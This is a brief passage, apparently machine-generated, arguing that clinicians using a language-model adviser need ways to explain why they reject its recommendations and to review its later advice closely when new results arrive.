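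Clinicians who use a language-model adviser need more than a "reject" button. They need to tell the system what is wrong and why, and then read its next recommendations with extra care, especially when new results arrive.
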